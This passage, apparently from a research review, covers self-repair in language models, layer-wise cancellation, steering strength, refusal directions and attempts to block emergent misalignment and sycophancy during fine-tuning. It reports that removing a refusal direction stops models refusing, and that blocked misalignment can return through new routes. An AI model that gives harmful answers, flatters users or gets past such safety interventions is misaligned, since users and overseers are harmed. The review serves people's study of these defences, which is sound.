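| +1 (unchanged) | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| −1 (swapped) | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| −3 | +3.9 | +3.3 |
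| −5 | +6.8 | +3.8 |
| −7 | +9.7 | +3.9 |

In the intact model, the neuron reduces the correct verdict's margin by 2.1 logits. The line gives a reduction of only 0.4 logits at λ = 0. An experimenter who removed the core's signal would therefore see the neuron's contribution rise by about 1.5 logits and might conclude that the neuron was compensating for the removal.

At λ = −1 the neuron helps by 1.1 logits because it still pushes against the core, which now favours the wrong verdict. With the core swapped, this one neuron restores 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. Counterweights vary in strength between models. In Llama, removing the corresponding neuron reduces the surviving margin on true statements by only 1.7%.

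The response flattens past λ = −1. The measured contribution ends at +3.9, while the line predicts +9.7. Extrapolating from ordinary doses to a strong intervention would overestimate this neuron's response by a factor of 2.5.

### How well the straight line holds

A backup that switches on only after a failure should stay at its usual level until the core's signal has dropped far enough, and then rise, whereas a counterweight should respond to the first small reduction. Ahmad and colleagues tested which pattern holds by fitting each line to measurements at +1, 0 and −1, and then measuring again at +½ and −½.

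Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Another seven had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance. Because this count considers only the slope, it could include directions with a somewhat curved response. In the new measurements at the half doses, which tested the shape, the lines accounted for 65% (Mistral) to 91% (Llama) of the variance, with a typical error of 9% of a direction's range.

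The test is weaker than these figures suggest, because the new doses lie between the old ones. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the responses at the new doses with about a quarter of the straight line's squared error, and a fitted curve did better still, so the real responses curve slightly. The line also needed separate intercepts for true and false statements. With one shared intercept, its predictions for Mistral were worse than using each direction's own average. The results count against a sudden switch, but they don't show that the response is exactly linear.

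The couplings seem to come from the trained network rather than from the experiment. The researchers compared the vector that the core writes with the weights through which each later direction reads the residual stream. Directions with greater overlap had steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 depending on the model. The overlap predicts how the slopes rank but not their exact size or sign, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also predicts a direction's effect in the intact model about equally well, so it may not measure the slope specifically.

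The leading counterweights respond the same way in the base versions of the four models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Normalisation cannot explain the change from opposing to supporting the verdict, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number. The 4.5% limit on normalisation's share comes from only three neurons and does not apply to ordinary ablation.

The results were more mixed when the researchers disturbed the verdict with a trained perturbation of many directions at once. They compared this perturbation with the dosed swap and with the two combined. Of 31 directions that had been inactive or opposed to the verdict, 15 came to support it on both kinds of statement under all three interventions. The couplings are therefore not specific to one procedure, but which directions respond depends on the intervention.

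### Why ordinary ablations give uncontrolled doses

Zero, mean and resample ablation each set the core to some value, so each corresponds to a point on the dose axis. That point depends on the prompts, and the experimenter usually doesn't know where it is.

Zero ablation gives a dose of 2m/Δ. In the example with activations of 3 and 1, this is −2 for the true statement. For the false statement, Δ changes sign, so the dose is +2. Setting the neuron to zero makes the true statement look very false and the false one look falser than before. Zero ablation would be neutral only if the midpoint m were zero, which is rare for such specialised neurons.

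Mean ablation does better on average. Suppose the average activation over the dataset is 2.1. For the same true statement, the dose is 2(2 − 2.1)/(−2) = +0.1, which is almost neutral. But another pair may have activations of 2.6 and 2.4, so m is 2.5 and Δ is −0.2. The same replacement then gives a dose of 2(2.5 − 2.1)/(−0.2) = −4. The activation changes only modestly, but dividing by a small contrast makes the dose large. In the real data, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

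The effect of resample ablation depends on which prompt supplies the replacement value. A value from another true statement leaves the dose near +1 and changes little, while a value from a false statement moves the dose to around −1. The average dose over many replacements can be zero even if no single run has a dose near zero.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that some of the apparent noise in self-repair is variation in dose, meaning how far the intervention moves λ. If a counterweight neuron has a slope of −0.5, moving from λ = +1 to λ = 0 raises its contribution by 0.5, and moving to λ = −1 raises it by 1.0. Two prompts could then show different amounts of repair even though the neuron has the same slope on both. This explanation is plausible for the choice between two names, where every sentence has a natural opposite. It is harder to apply to the scatter that Rushing and Nanda found on ordinary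 text, where a passage has no obvious opposite and nobody has measured the doses.

### The backup heads as counterweights

All the evidence so far comes from one task and from directions the researchers chose themselves, so they repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small, using the name-choosing task and the heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified. Each pair now consisted of one sentence and the same sentence with its two names swapped, and the core was two of the three name-mover heads. Ten of the known heads are in later layers, where a change to the core can affect them.

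Seven of the ten had a reliable slope and a roughly straight response, and all seven were counterweights. They were the main copy-suppressing head, a third name mover and five backup heads. The suppressing head had a slope of −0.89, and the next largest slope was −0.13, for a backup head. Two more backup heads had slopes too small to distinguish from zero.

The tenth head, which also suppresses names, had a curved response. It receives the name movers' signal largely through the main suppressing head, which was also responding to the change. When the researchers changed the main suppressing head together with the name movers, the tenth head's response became straight. A later component can look irregular because another component is between it and the one being changed.

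Opposition could also explain backup heads, which had seemed hard to explain this way because they add support for the correct name. Under the straight-line law, a head can support the correct name in the intact model and still have a negative slope. For example, a head with own = 0.3 and γ = −0.1 would contribute 0.2 normally and 0.3 once the name movers carried no signal. The name movers would slightly reduce its contribution on every prompt, which fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it.

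This second test still covers only a choice between two answers at a single token, so it doesn't show how counterweights behave over a long reply. Neither test shows how much of a model's total compensation the listed components account for.

In the three models with two core neurons, changing both neurons at once by a small dose caused a larger response than the sum of the responses to changing each one alone. An engineer who tested each neuron separately would therefore underestimate the compensation for removing both.

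### Neighbouring layers that partly cancel each other

Opposition also appears between whole layers. Patrawala and colleagues measured it with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. They compared each layer's total output to the residual stream with that of other layers and averaged the similarity over about 100,000 tokens of text.

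In the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families, the average similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers was typically between −0.15 and −0.3, and as low as −0.4. If two layers write vectors of equal length with a similarity of −0.2, the second removes a fifth of what the first wrote. On average, the outputs of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions.

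A similarity of −0.2 is large in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where two random vectors are almost always nearly at right angles. Real layers use only part of that space, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on different tokens. These similarities averaged almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The opposition on the same token is several times that standard deviation.

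The amount of cancellation depends on the token. If every neighbouring pair with a similarity below −0.1 counts as a cancellation, Llama 3.1 8B averages about 12 cancellations on a line break and between 7 and 8 on the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation have the most, and the marker at the start of the text has none. The count rises by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that cancellation helps the model interpret tokens whose meaning depends on their context.

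MLPs do most of the cancelling. Their outputs tend to oppose both the preceding MLP output and the preceding attention output, while attention outputs tend to reinforce each other. McGrath and colleagues also traced much of the response in Chinchilla 7B to MLPs, but those MLPs were late in the network. Cancellation between neighbours is strongest in the first two-thirds.

### What the next layer cancels and what it reinforces

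Two layers may produce opposite outputs because one responds to the other or because both respond to something earlier. To test which, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's output before the next layer received it, replacing the output a with (1 + α)a, where α was between −1 and 1.

The opposition grew almost linearly with α up to α = 1, which doubled the layer's output. At α = −1, which removed the output, the similarity became positive in many cases, most strongly in earlier layers. In those cases, the next layer wrote some of what the missing output would have supplied. Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing the output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that a separate kind of self-repair may explain the positive similarity.

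The next question was whether a layer shrinks everything that its predecessor wrote or cancels only parts of it. For a small push Δ to a layer's input, the change in its output is approximately JΔ. J, the Jacobian, is a matrix of the layer's responses to small changes in each dimension. Patrawala and colleagues averaged J with its transpose and computed the eigenvectors of the result. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue e gives the layer's response along that direction. After a push of size s, the amount left in the stream along that direction is

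(1 + e)s.

An eigenvalue of −1 cancels the push, an eigenvalue of 0 leaves it unchanged, and an eigenvalue of 0.5 turns a push of 2 into 3. A push can still have an effect when the eigenvalue is −1, because the layer may also write in other directions.

The researchers examined 50 cases in which neighbouring layers opposed each other and 50 in which they did not. For each, they looked at the 50 directions that made up the largest parts of the earlier layer's output. Where the layers opposed each other, the eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5, which means the later layer was cancelling some parts of the output almost completely and strengthening others. Where the layers did not oppose each other, most eigenvalues were close to 0. The 50 directions cover only a little over 15% of the variance in the earlier layer's output, so the pattern may be less clear in the rest.

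Patrawala and colleagues offer the propose-and-reject hypothesis to explain this. One layer writes several possible interpretations of a token, and the next layer uses the context to remove the wrong ones. In their example, a layer processing the token "202" in "1,808,202" might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might keep only the one that fits the surrounding digits. The hypothesis accounts for the selective cancellation and its growth with context. But nobody has yet identified the cancelled directions and shown that they represent rejected interpretations, so the hypothesis remains untested.

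Normalisation seems unlikely to explain the cancellation. Layers read a rescaled version of the residual stream that doesn't preserve its length, so one layer may write too much and the next may correct the excess. But this would produce a uniform reduction, and the eigenvalues show a selective one. The cancellation also persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalise their layers differently.

### Why steering may need such large vectors

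If a layer cancels part of what the previous layer writes, it may also cancel part of a steering vector. But Patrawala and colleagues found that the cancellation did not keep up as they amplified a layer's output further. They report in one passage that it begins to weaken at twice the normal output, and in another that it does so at three times.

Opposition from later components may be why steering often needs extreme strengths. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues amplified some features to as much as ten times their highest normal activation. Suppose the next layer cancels half of any steering push but can't remove more than 2 units. A push of 4 leaves 2, and a push of 12 leaves 10, so tripling the push makes the remaining effect five times as large. Someone who tuned the strength at low values would then get a much larger effect than expected at high ones.

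No experiment has tested this explanation directly. Patrawala and colleagues amplified a layer's whole natural output, whereas a steering vector adds a single direction, which the next layer might cancel, ignore or reinforce. They propose using the Jacobian to find directions that the next layer leaves unchanged and steering along those. If cancellation is the obstacle to steering, these vectors should work at lower strengths. But the Jacobian is most accurate for small changes, and its error was about 5% even for changes within a tenth of the layer's normal output.

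Cancellation also complicates the choice of a steering vector. A sparse autoencoder trained on one layer's output learns directions for whatever that layer writes, including content that the next layer removes. A researcher could find a latent with a clear meaning, steer with it, and see little effect because the model rarely uses that content afterward.

### Correcting a push over many layers

Cancellation doesn't have to happen in the next layer. *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) studied two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which start with a reply made entirely of mask tokens and fill it in over many steps, in no fixed order. The models receive no explicit signal of how far along they are, but small networks trained on their residual streams can estimate the share of tokens already filled in.

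The researchers tried to shift this internal estimate by subtracting the average activation for the current stage at each step and adding the average for a different stage. In layer 29 of LLaDA, shifting the estimate towards a later stage made the model more confident in its predictions, and shifting it towards an earlier stage made it less confident. In early layers, the same intervention had little more effect on the output than adding a random vector of equal length.

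To find out why, Rulli and colleagues shifted the estimate in layer 6 and read it again in every later layer. It gradually returned towards its normal value, and by the final layers it was almost the same as in an undisturbed run. But when they pushed the estimate to an extreme target, such as "completely filled in", part of the error remained at the end.

Later layers may make this correction by working out the share again from the mask tokens, which the steering vector leaves in the input, rather than by opposing the vector. Rulli and colleagues conclude that the models recompute the estimate several times, although they have not found the components that do it. They also found that attention and MLP outputs represent the estimate in opposite directions, and suggest that this may help with the correction. Either way, the effect of steering an early layer can fade even if no component was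 a backup for another.

### Repair or release of opposition

Both cases in McGrath and colleagues' toy model fit the straight-line law exactly, even though the law seems to be evidence for release over repair. In their example, with an input of 2, the two later components have these values.

| | own | γ | Contribution at λ = +1 | Contribution at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
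| Self-repair | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The slopes are identical, and only the intercepts differ. A negative slope therefore shows that a component responds gradually as the signal falls, but not that it was opposing the correct answer beforehand.

Most of the strong counterweights in Ahmad and colleagues' study look like erasure. The one in Gemma lowers the verdict by 2.1 logits in the intact model. Qwen's strongest counterweight lowers it by about 2.9 logits on each kind of statement in the intact model and still lowers it by 0.5 after the swap, so it never supports the verdict within the normal range. But neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral has an intercept of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. On this line, it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and about 0.1 logits once the core's signal is gone, which is the pattern McGrath and colleagues call self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues count this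 neuron as a counterweight too. They also acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that respond only after an ablation.

Patrawala and colleagues' scaling experiment suggests the same thing. If a layer only stopped cancelling its predecessor, removing the predecessor's output should bring the similarity to about zero. In the cases where the similarity became positive, the later layer did more than stop opposing its predecessor.

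The largest responses measured this way are therefore better described as the release of opposition, though some smaller ones still look like repair. Opposition also seems to take more than one form, since GPT-2 has backup heads and copy suppression but no systematic cancellation between neighbouring layers. In Gemma, the counterweight in layer 38 responds to core neurons in layers 28 and 33, which are too far away for cancellation between neighbours to explain. The counterweight and the cancellation between neighbours may still be related, because averages over whole layers could hide opposition between a few neurons, but neither study shows that they share a mechanism.

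Standing opposition is useful to an engineer because it should be possible to find before removing anything. In GPT-2 Small, the overlap between the name movers' output and the weights that determine where a later head attends correlated with the size of that head's slope (rank correlation 0.82 across the ten heads). This is encouraging, but Wang et al. and McDougall et al. had already identified those ten heads. Gong et al. had to find backup heads among all the others, and the best method that used only the intact model did much worse than one that removed the name movers first.

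## Behaviour that persists when one direction is blocked

If behaviour doesn't change when a direction is blocked, that result alone doesn't show why the behaviour survived. A second route may have been active all along (redundancy), or another route may have changed in response to the block (compensation). If the model was still training, it may also have learned a route it did not use before (relearning).

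### Two routes, either of which is enough

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever route A or route B delivers a signal of 1 (an OR gate). In one version of the model, both routes always deliver 1. In another, B delivers 0 while A works and 1 when A is gone.

| Intervention | Both routes always active | B active only without A |
|---|---|---|
| None | refuses | refuses |
| Remove A | refuses | refuses |
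| Remove B | refuses | refuses |
| Remove A and B | answers | answers |
| Remove A, hold B at its ordinary output | refuses | answers |

Removing either route alone has no effect, so someone who tests one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. Removing both shows that they do matter, but the result is the same for redundancy and compensation. Only the test in the last row, which holds B at its ordinary output, distinguishes the two. If the behaviour survives, B's ordinary output was already enough, and if it stops, the behaviour depended on a change in B.

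Relearning needs a different test because the weights change. The experimenter keeps the block in place and continues training. If the behaviour is absent at first and returns later, the model has learned to produce it without the blocked direction.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that damaging a working model cannot reveal every part of an OR gate. The reverse procedure, which starts with a damaged model and restores one connection at a time, can reveal them all. In the first version above, restoring either A or B alone brings refusal back. But this procedure fails on an AND gate, where a behaviour needs both routes, so restoring only one does nothing.

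### Searching for a dormant backup

In the second version, B outputs 0 whenever A works, and a component with no role at all might do the same. Gong and colleagues prove that the two can have the same activation in the intact model, the same influence on the output for small changes, and the same lack of effect when removed, so no score based on these measurements can tell them apart.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore removes each candidate twice, once with the known components in place and once without them. The score is

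score = (size of effect with the known components removed) − (size of effect with them present).

If A is the known component, B scores 1 − 0 = 1, and an irrelevant component scores 0 − 0 = 0. B also scores 1 when both routes are always active, so a high score reveals an alternative route but doesn't show that the route changed.

To test for a change, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 Small and froze the eight heads with the highest scores at their ordinary outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with about 0.27 when they froze eight random heads instead. The high-scoring heads were therefore compensating, at least in part.

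The method is better at producing a shortlist of likely backups than at showing that no backup remains. It usually ranked true backup heads above other heads, but its average precision, which measures how many of the top-ranked heads are true backups, was 0.56 out of 1. On four kinds of head, including two outside the name task, the score agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was 0.12. The engineer must also know which components to remove first.

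### How many directions control refusal

Refusal is the best-studied example of a behaviour that seemed to depend on a single direction. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that adding one direction to the residual stream made models refuse, and removing it stopped them from refusing. If refusal depended on nothing else, an engineer would need to monitor only that direction.

Wang and colleagues studied how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably. They defined a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the number t for which control improves as the set of directions grows to t and hardly improves after that. This must hold both when the directions are added to the model's activations and when they are removed. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

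For refusals that come from safety training, adding a single direction was enough to induce refusal and removing it was enough to prevent it, as Arditi and colleagues had found. But different extraction methods produced distinct directions that worked about equally well. Removing any one of them prevented refusal, whereas in an OR gate the remaining routes would preserve it. The directions may overlap, or refusal may need several of them at once.

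Wang and colleagues also studied general refusal, where an instruction tells the model to decline everything, including a harmless question about nuclear fission. Even five directions did not reliably control it. In Llama, adding more than about three directions brought no further benefit, and removing directions had little effect in any of the four test settings. In Qwen, removal changed the refusals but also made many replies incoherent. The directions for safety refusal did little to suppress general refusal in either model, so blocking one kind of refusal can leave the other in place. The experiments held no later component fixed, so they don't show whether anything compensated.

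Safety refusal may be a mixture of different kinds of refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates the single refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B into components for two categories of refusal, whose cosine similarities to the original direction are 0.68 and 0.24. A test on one category could therefore miss a route the model uses for the other.

Strong steering can make several distinct refusal directions look like one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several refusal directions at a range of strengths. At high strength, they all produce nearly the same refusal rate. At moderate strength, directions related to safety and content policy raise refusal steeply, while those related to missing abilities or unclear requests raise it more gradually.

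### Adding and removing are not mirror images

In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether turning refusal on and turning it off take equally small changes, as they should if refusal worked like a switch. They used harmless two-option questions, with one prompt that asked the model to answer and a matched prompt that told it to withhold the answer. They then copied parts of the residual stream from each run into the other.

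In Qwen2.5-7B, copying only the state at the last token position from the answering run restored the correct answer. After the reverse copy, the model still answered half the time and never explicitly refused. When the researchers copied the last three positions instead, it stopped answering and explicitly refused in 84% of cases. Models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families showed the same asymmetry to varying degrees.

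Liu and colleagues also told the model to give the wrong option instead of refusing, to check whether any strong instruction would produce this result. With that instruction, copying a single position worked in both directions, so the asymmetry seems to come from refusal, at least in this setting.

Refusal needs a wider change, possibly because information also reaches the answer through earlier positions. An edit at a later position cannot affect those positions, because information in these models flows only forwards. Any information they contributed to the answer was therefore present before the edit, which points to redundancy. But attention heads at later positions might have drawn more information from them after the edit, which would be compensation. The experiment doesn't distinguish redundancy from compensation.

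A direction can describe most of the difference between two states without controlling which one the model produces. Liu and colleagues also averaged the difference between the refusing and answering states over 256 pairs. This average direction accounted for 84% to 89% of the differences' squared length at the three layers they examined, but adding it suppressed answers more readily than it produced coherent refusals. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, the average direction was similarly dominant, but adding or removing it had almost no effect on behaviour.

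### Blocking a direction while the model learns

The cases so far kept the model's weights fixed. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, changes the weights and gives the model many chances to learn a behaviour another way when one direction is blocked. Researchers often study this with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated topics.

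Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to teach a model a narrow task without a broader trait. The method removes chosen directions from the residual stream throughout training and restores them afterwards. Writing along a removed direction cannot reduce the training error, so training does not push the model to strengthen it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the method left about a tenth of the misalignment from insecure code in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about a sixth in Mistral-Small-24B.

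*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested a similar block on Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf extracted the directions before any harmful training by having the model read identical text attributed to a reckless speaker and to a careful one. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

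The model also failed to learn the narrow task of giving bad advice in one field, and its score fell from 0.902 to zero. The score comes from the same alignment rating as the main result, so a general improvement in alignment would lower it automatically. The experiment therefore can't show whether the block removed only misalignment or a wider ability to play a bad character.

The timing of the block made a large difference. When Nadaf removed the same directions from a model that had already finished the harmful training, misalignment fell by only 36%. The remaining misalignment may have come through other routes, or removing directions after training may be less effective. Drake and Eberstadt also removed a misalignment direction from a finished model, and its misalignment rate fell from 21% to 10%.

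Removing a direction can also make a model more misaligned if the direction came from a different fine-tune. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on bad medical advice had a misalignment rate of 4.48%. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing a direction taken from a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

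Blocking weight changes along a direction is not the same as blocking activations along it. When Nadaf prevented the weights that write to the residual stream from changing along the chosen directions, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. Training presumably changed the weights along other directions, and the network then converted activity along those into activity along the blocked ones.

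### When training finds a new route

The clearest case of relearning comes from Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 latents in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause and reduce misalignment. During fine-tuning, they penalised any movement of these latents in the harmful direction compared with the original model. For a latent that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

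max(0, activation now − original activation)².

An activation that rises from 2 to 5 incurs a penalty of 9, and one that falls from 2 to 1 incurs none. A multiplier sets how heavily the penalty is weighted relative to the ordinary training error.

After one pass through data containing bad financial advice, misalignment was 40% without the penalty and 2.8% with a very strong one. However, with that strong penalty, 12% of the replies were incoherent. A moderate penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data, while the models still learned most of the narrow task. With more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties.

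Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for the return of misalignment. The latents might have changed their meaning, later layers might have learned to get around the constraint, or misalignment might have moved to other directions at or before layer 20. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, which is weak evidence against the first explanation. To test the second, they froze every layer after layer 20, and misalignment still returned.

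They then took a model in which misalignment had returned and replaced its layer-20 state with the original model's as it generated each token. The misalignment disappeared even though the later layers kept their new weights, so the harmful signal must have been present by layer 20. A new search found other latents in that layer that could steer misalignment, and penalising them together with the first 20 latents kept the misalignment rate lower.

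The model may have learned to make more use of existing directions rather than building new ones, in which case a search of the original model for active routes would have missed them. A block that works after one round of training may not work after the next.

### Supplying the trait during training

When a direction is blocked during fine-tuning, training still pushes the model to find another route, because the data reward the unwanted trait. Preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper on persona vectors, tries to remove that pressure. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait such as sycophancy. The researchers add it during fine-tuning, so that the weights don't have to change to produce the trait, and stop adding it afterwards.

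In a simplified case, suppose the original model has 1 unit of sycophancy along this direction and fitting the data requires 4. If the added vector supplies v units, the weights learn to supply the remaining 3 − v. Removing the vector then leaves 1 + (3 − v) = 4 − v units.

| Vector added in training | Change the weights learn | Sycophancy after the vector is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | 4 |
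| +3 | 0 | 1 |
| +5 | −2 | −1 |
| −2 | +5 | 6 |

The last row shows why steering away from a trait during training can backfire. Drake and Eberstadt did this while training a model on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50% across three training runs. Random vectors of the same size did not raise it. In this case, training seems to have changed the weights to compensate for the vector, and that change remained after the vector was removed.

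If the third row is right, too much steering towards a trait will push the trait below its original level. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, found something similar when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmless medical data. Sycophancy and hallucination (making things up) did not increase when they trained without steering, but fell from their ordinary levels to about zero when they trained with it.

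They also taught the model 1,000 new facts, which made it hallucinate more. Preventative steering, which adds the hallucination vector at every layer during training, kept hallucination at its original level. The model then answered 79% of questions about the new facts correctly, compared with 93% after ordinary training. Steering the finished model to achieve the same reduction in hallucination cut accuracy to 37%.

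This success did not carry over to a harder test in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026), which trained three models on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination and added the vector at only one layer. Without steering, the trained models scored between 89% and 100% on the unwanted trait. At the strongest setting, sycophancy was still 28% in Llama-3.1-8B and 76% in Qwen2.5-14B, and hallucination ranged from 70% to 95% across the three models. The data may reward a trait through several directions or layers, so that a vector at one layer supplies only part of it. But the two studies also used different data, so the number of layers may not explain the gap.

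*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared preventative steering with concept ablation in nine settings where the data taught one wanted trait, such as replying in French, and one unwanted trait. On average, preventative steering struck a better balance between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one, but the results varied widely between settings and the uncertainty was large.

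A model can also learn an unwanted trait that appears only under certain prompts. *Preventative Steering Has Advantages over Inoculation* (Samyani et al., 2026) compares preventative steering with inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted trait during training and drops the request afterwards. When the researchers put the request back, models trained with preventative steering usually showed less of the trait than models trained with inoculation prompting. A reader objected that the misalignment tests used only eight questions, too few to support conclusions about rates of 1% or 2%.

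Preventative steering can also change behaviour that it does not target. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, training on the hallucination data made the models much more willing to comply with harmful requests, and steering with the hallucination vector reversed much of this. On one standard test, compliance in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while hallucination was still at 77%. Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, whose direction varied between safety tests. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by at most 2.1 percentage points in any series of runs, so checking only the target trait and general ability would have missed the change in refusal.

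## Llama-3.3-70B returning to the topic while it is being steered

A model writing a long reply can also compensate for an intervention by reacting to its own text. If a steering vector pulls the first sentences off topic, the model can respond to those sentences as it continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupts an off-topic reply with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and returns to the user's question while it is still being steered. They call this endogenous steering resistance.

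### Steering a model away from the question

McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B and four smaller models 38 "explain how" prompts about everyday skills, such as folding a fitted sheet or solving a quadratic equation. The smaller models were Llama-3.1-8B and the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2. Without steering, all five models answer well, with average scores between 88 and 92 out of 100.

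In each steered trial, the researchers picked a random latent from a sparse autoencoder and added its direction to the residual stream at one layer, for every token the model generated. To keep the latent unrelated to the question, they excluded the 100 latents most active in the model's ordinary answer. Where the latents had labels, they also dropped the more abstract half, because drift towards Hawaiian tourism is easier to recognise as a mistake than drift towards a diplomatic tone.

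A steering strength that ruins a reply with one latent can have no visible effect with another, so the researchers calibrated the strength for each latent until the model's first attempts at an answer averaged 30 out of 100. Few individual replies score near 30, since most either stay largely on topic or leave it completely.

Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, judged the responses. It split each response into separate attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started over, and scored each attempt for how well it answered the question and avoided the steered topic. A response with two or more attempts contains a restart, and it counts as a recovery if the last attempt scores higher than the first, even by a few points.

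### How often the model recovers

In one trial, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while boosting a latent for positions of the human body. The model first explained probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, and the judge scored this attempt 0. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a more relevant explanation, which scored 75. The second attempt still mentioned Snell's law, which describes how light bends, so the steering still had some influence.

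Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials. About half of the restarts led to a better answer, so it recovered in 3.8% of trials. None of the four smaller models recovered in more than 1% of trials, and Gemma-2-2B restarted only five times in almost 5,000. Without steering, the judge found no restarts in 7,892 trials, so the models don't normally correct themselves on these questions. Four other language models regraded a sample of responses, and each also ranked Llama-3.3-70B well above the rest.

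Llama-3.3-70B also recovered when the steering vectors did not come from a sparse autoencoder. McKenzie and colleagues built vectors from the model's activations on the titles of random Wikipedia articles, and the model recovered in about ten of 278 trials (3.6%) with these vectors.

Recovery seems to occur only within a narrow range of steering strengths. Weak steering doesn't take the reply off topic, and very strong steering reduces it to repetition that the model cannot correct. The researchers tested ten strengths, this time using the same value for all latents, and found the most recoveries slightly below the average calibrated strength. The rate there was only 1.0%, or about two recoveries in 226 responses, so the position of the peak is uncertain. The rate was low because a shared value is too strong for some latents and too weak for others.

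The gap between the large model and the small ones is also hard to interpret. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80, although the autoencoder came from layer 50, because the earlier layer produced clearer recoveries. They steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19 of 32. This left the 70B model 47 layers in which to respond to the steering, compared with 13 for the 8B model. They suggest that the additional computation may help the model correct itself, and acknowledge that choosing a layer by its results could bias the comparison. They also cannot separate the effect of size from differences in architecture and training.

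### Restarting after reading off-topic text

The model could restart its answer because of the off-topic text already in its context, so a restart alone doesn't show that the model monitors its internal state and detects the steering. Similarly, a person who found half a page about body positions in an answer about probability would know that something had gone wrong without access to the writer's thoughts.

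To test this explanation, McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of off-topic replies that Llama-3.3-70B had written under steering. They then ran the model without steering, so there was no vector to detect, and had it continue its answer from these openings, a technique called prefilling.

| Off-topic text supplied | Trials | Runs with a restart |
|---|---|---|
| 500 characters | 200 | 7.0% |
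| 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% |
| 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% |
| 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% |

About 95% of these restarts improved the answer. On the same questions with steering but no prefilled text, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts helped. This restart rate is lower than the 7.4% in the main experiment because this experiment required long off-topic replies to copy from, which excluded questions where the model had corrected itself early.

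The control shows that a restart doesn't require the model to detect the vector, because off-topic text alone is enough. Internal signals may still play a part when the vector is present. The steered runs also began from the question alone, so the two groups did not continue from identical text. Giving the steered runs the same off-topic opening would have better isolated the vector's effect. Still, the large difference in success suggests that steering mainly hinders a correction the model could otherwise make.

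### Staying on topic after a restart

The vector is still active after the restart, so the model could drift off topic again. It often doesn't, possibly because on-topic text tends to lead to more on-topic text. Once the model has written two sentences about probability, a third is likely even if nothing inside the network opposes the vector.

McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B had recovered. For each one, they compared three pieces of text, all written under steering, and had a judge score how relevant each was to the question.

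| Text that the judge scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reply with nothing supplied in advance | 8.7 |
| Continuation of a supplied on-topic opening | 30.4 |
| What the model wrote after its own restart | 54.5 |

The supplied opening came from an unsteered answer and was as long as the text that followed the model's restart. It raised the score by about 22 points, while the model's own restart raised it by about 46. A generic on-topic opening of the same length therefore accounts for about half of the improvement.

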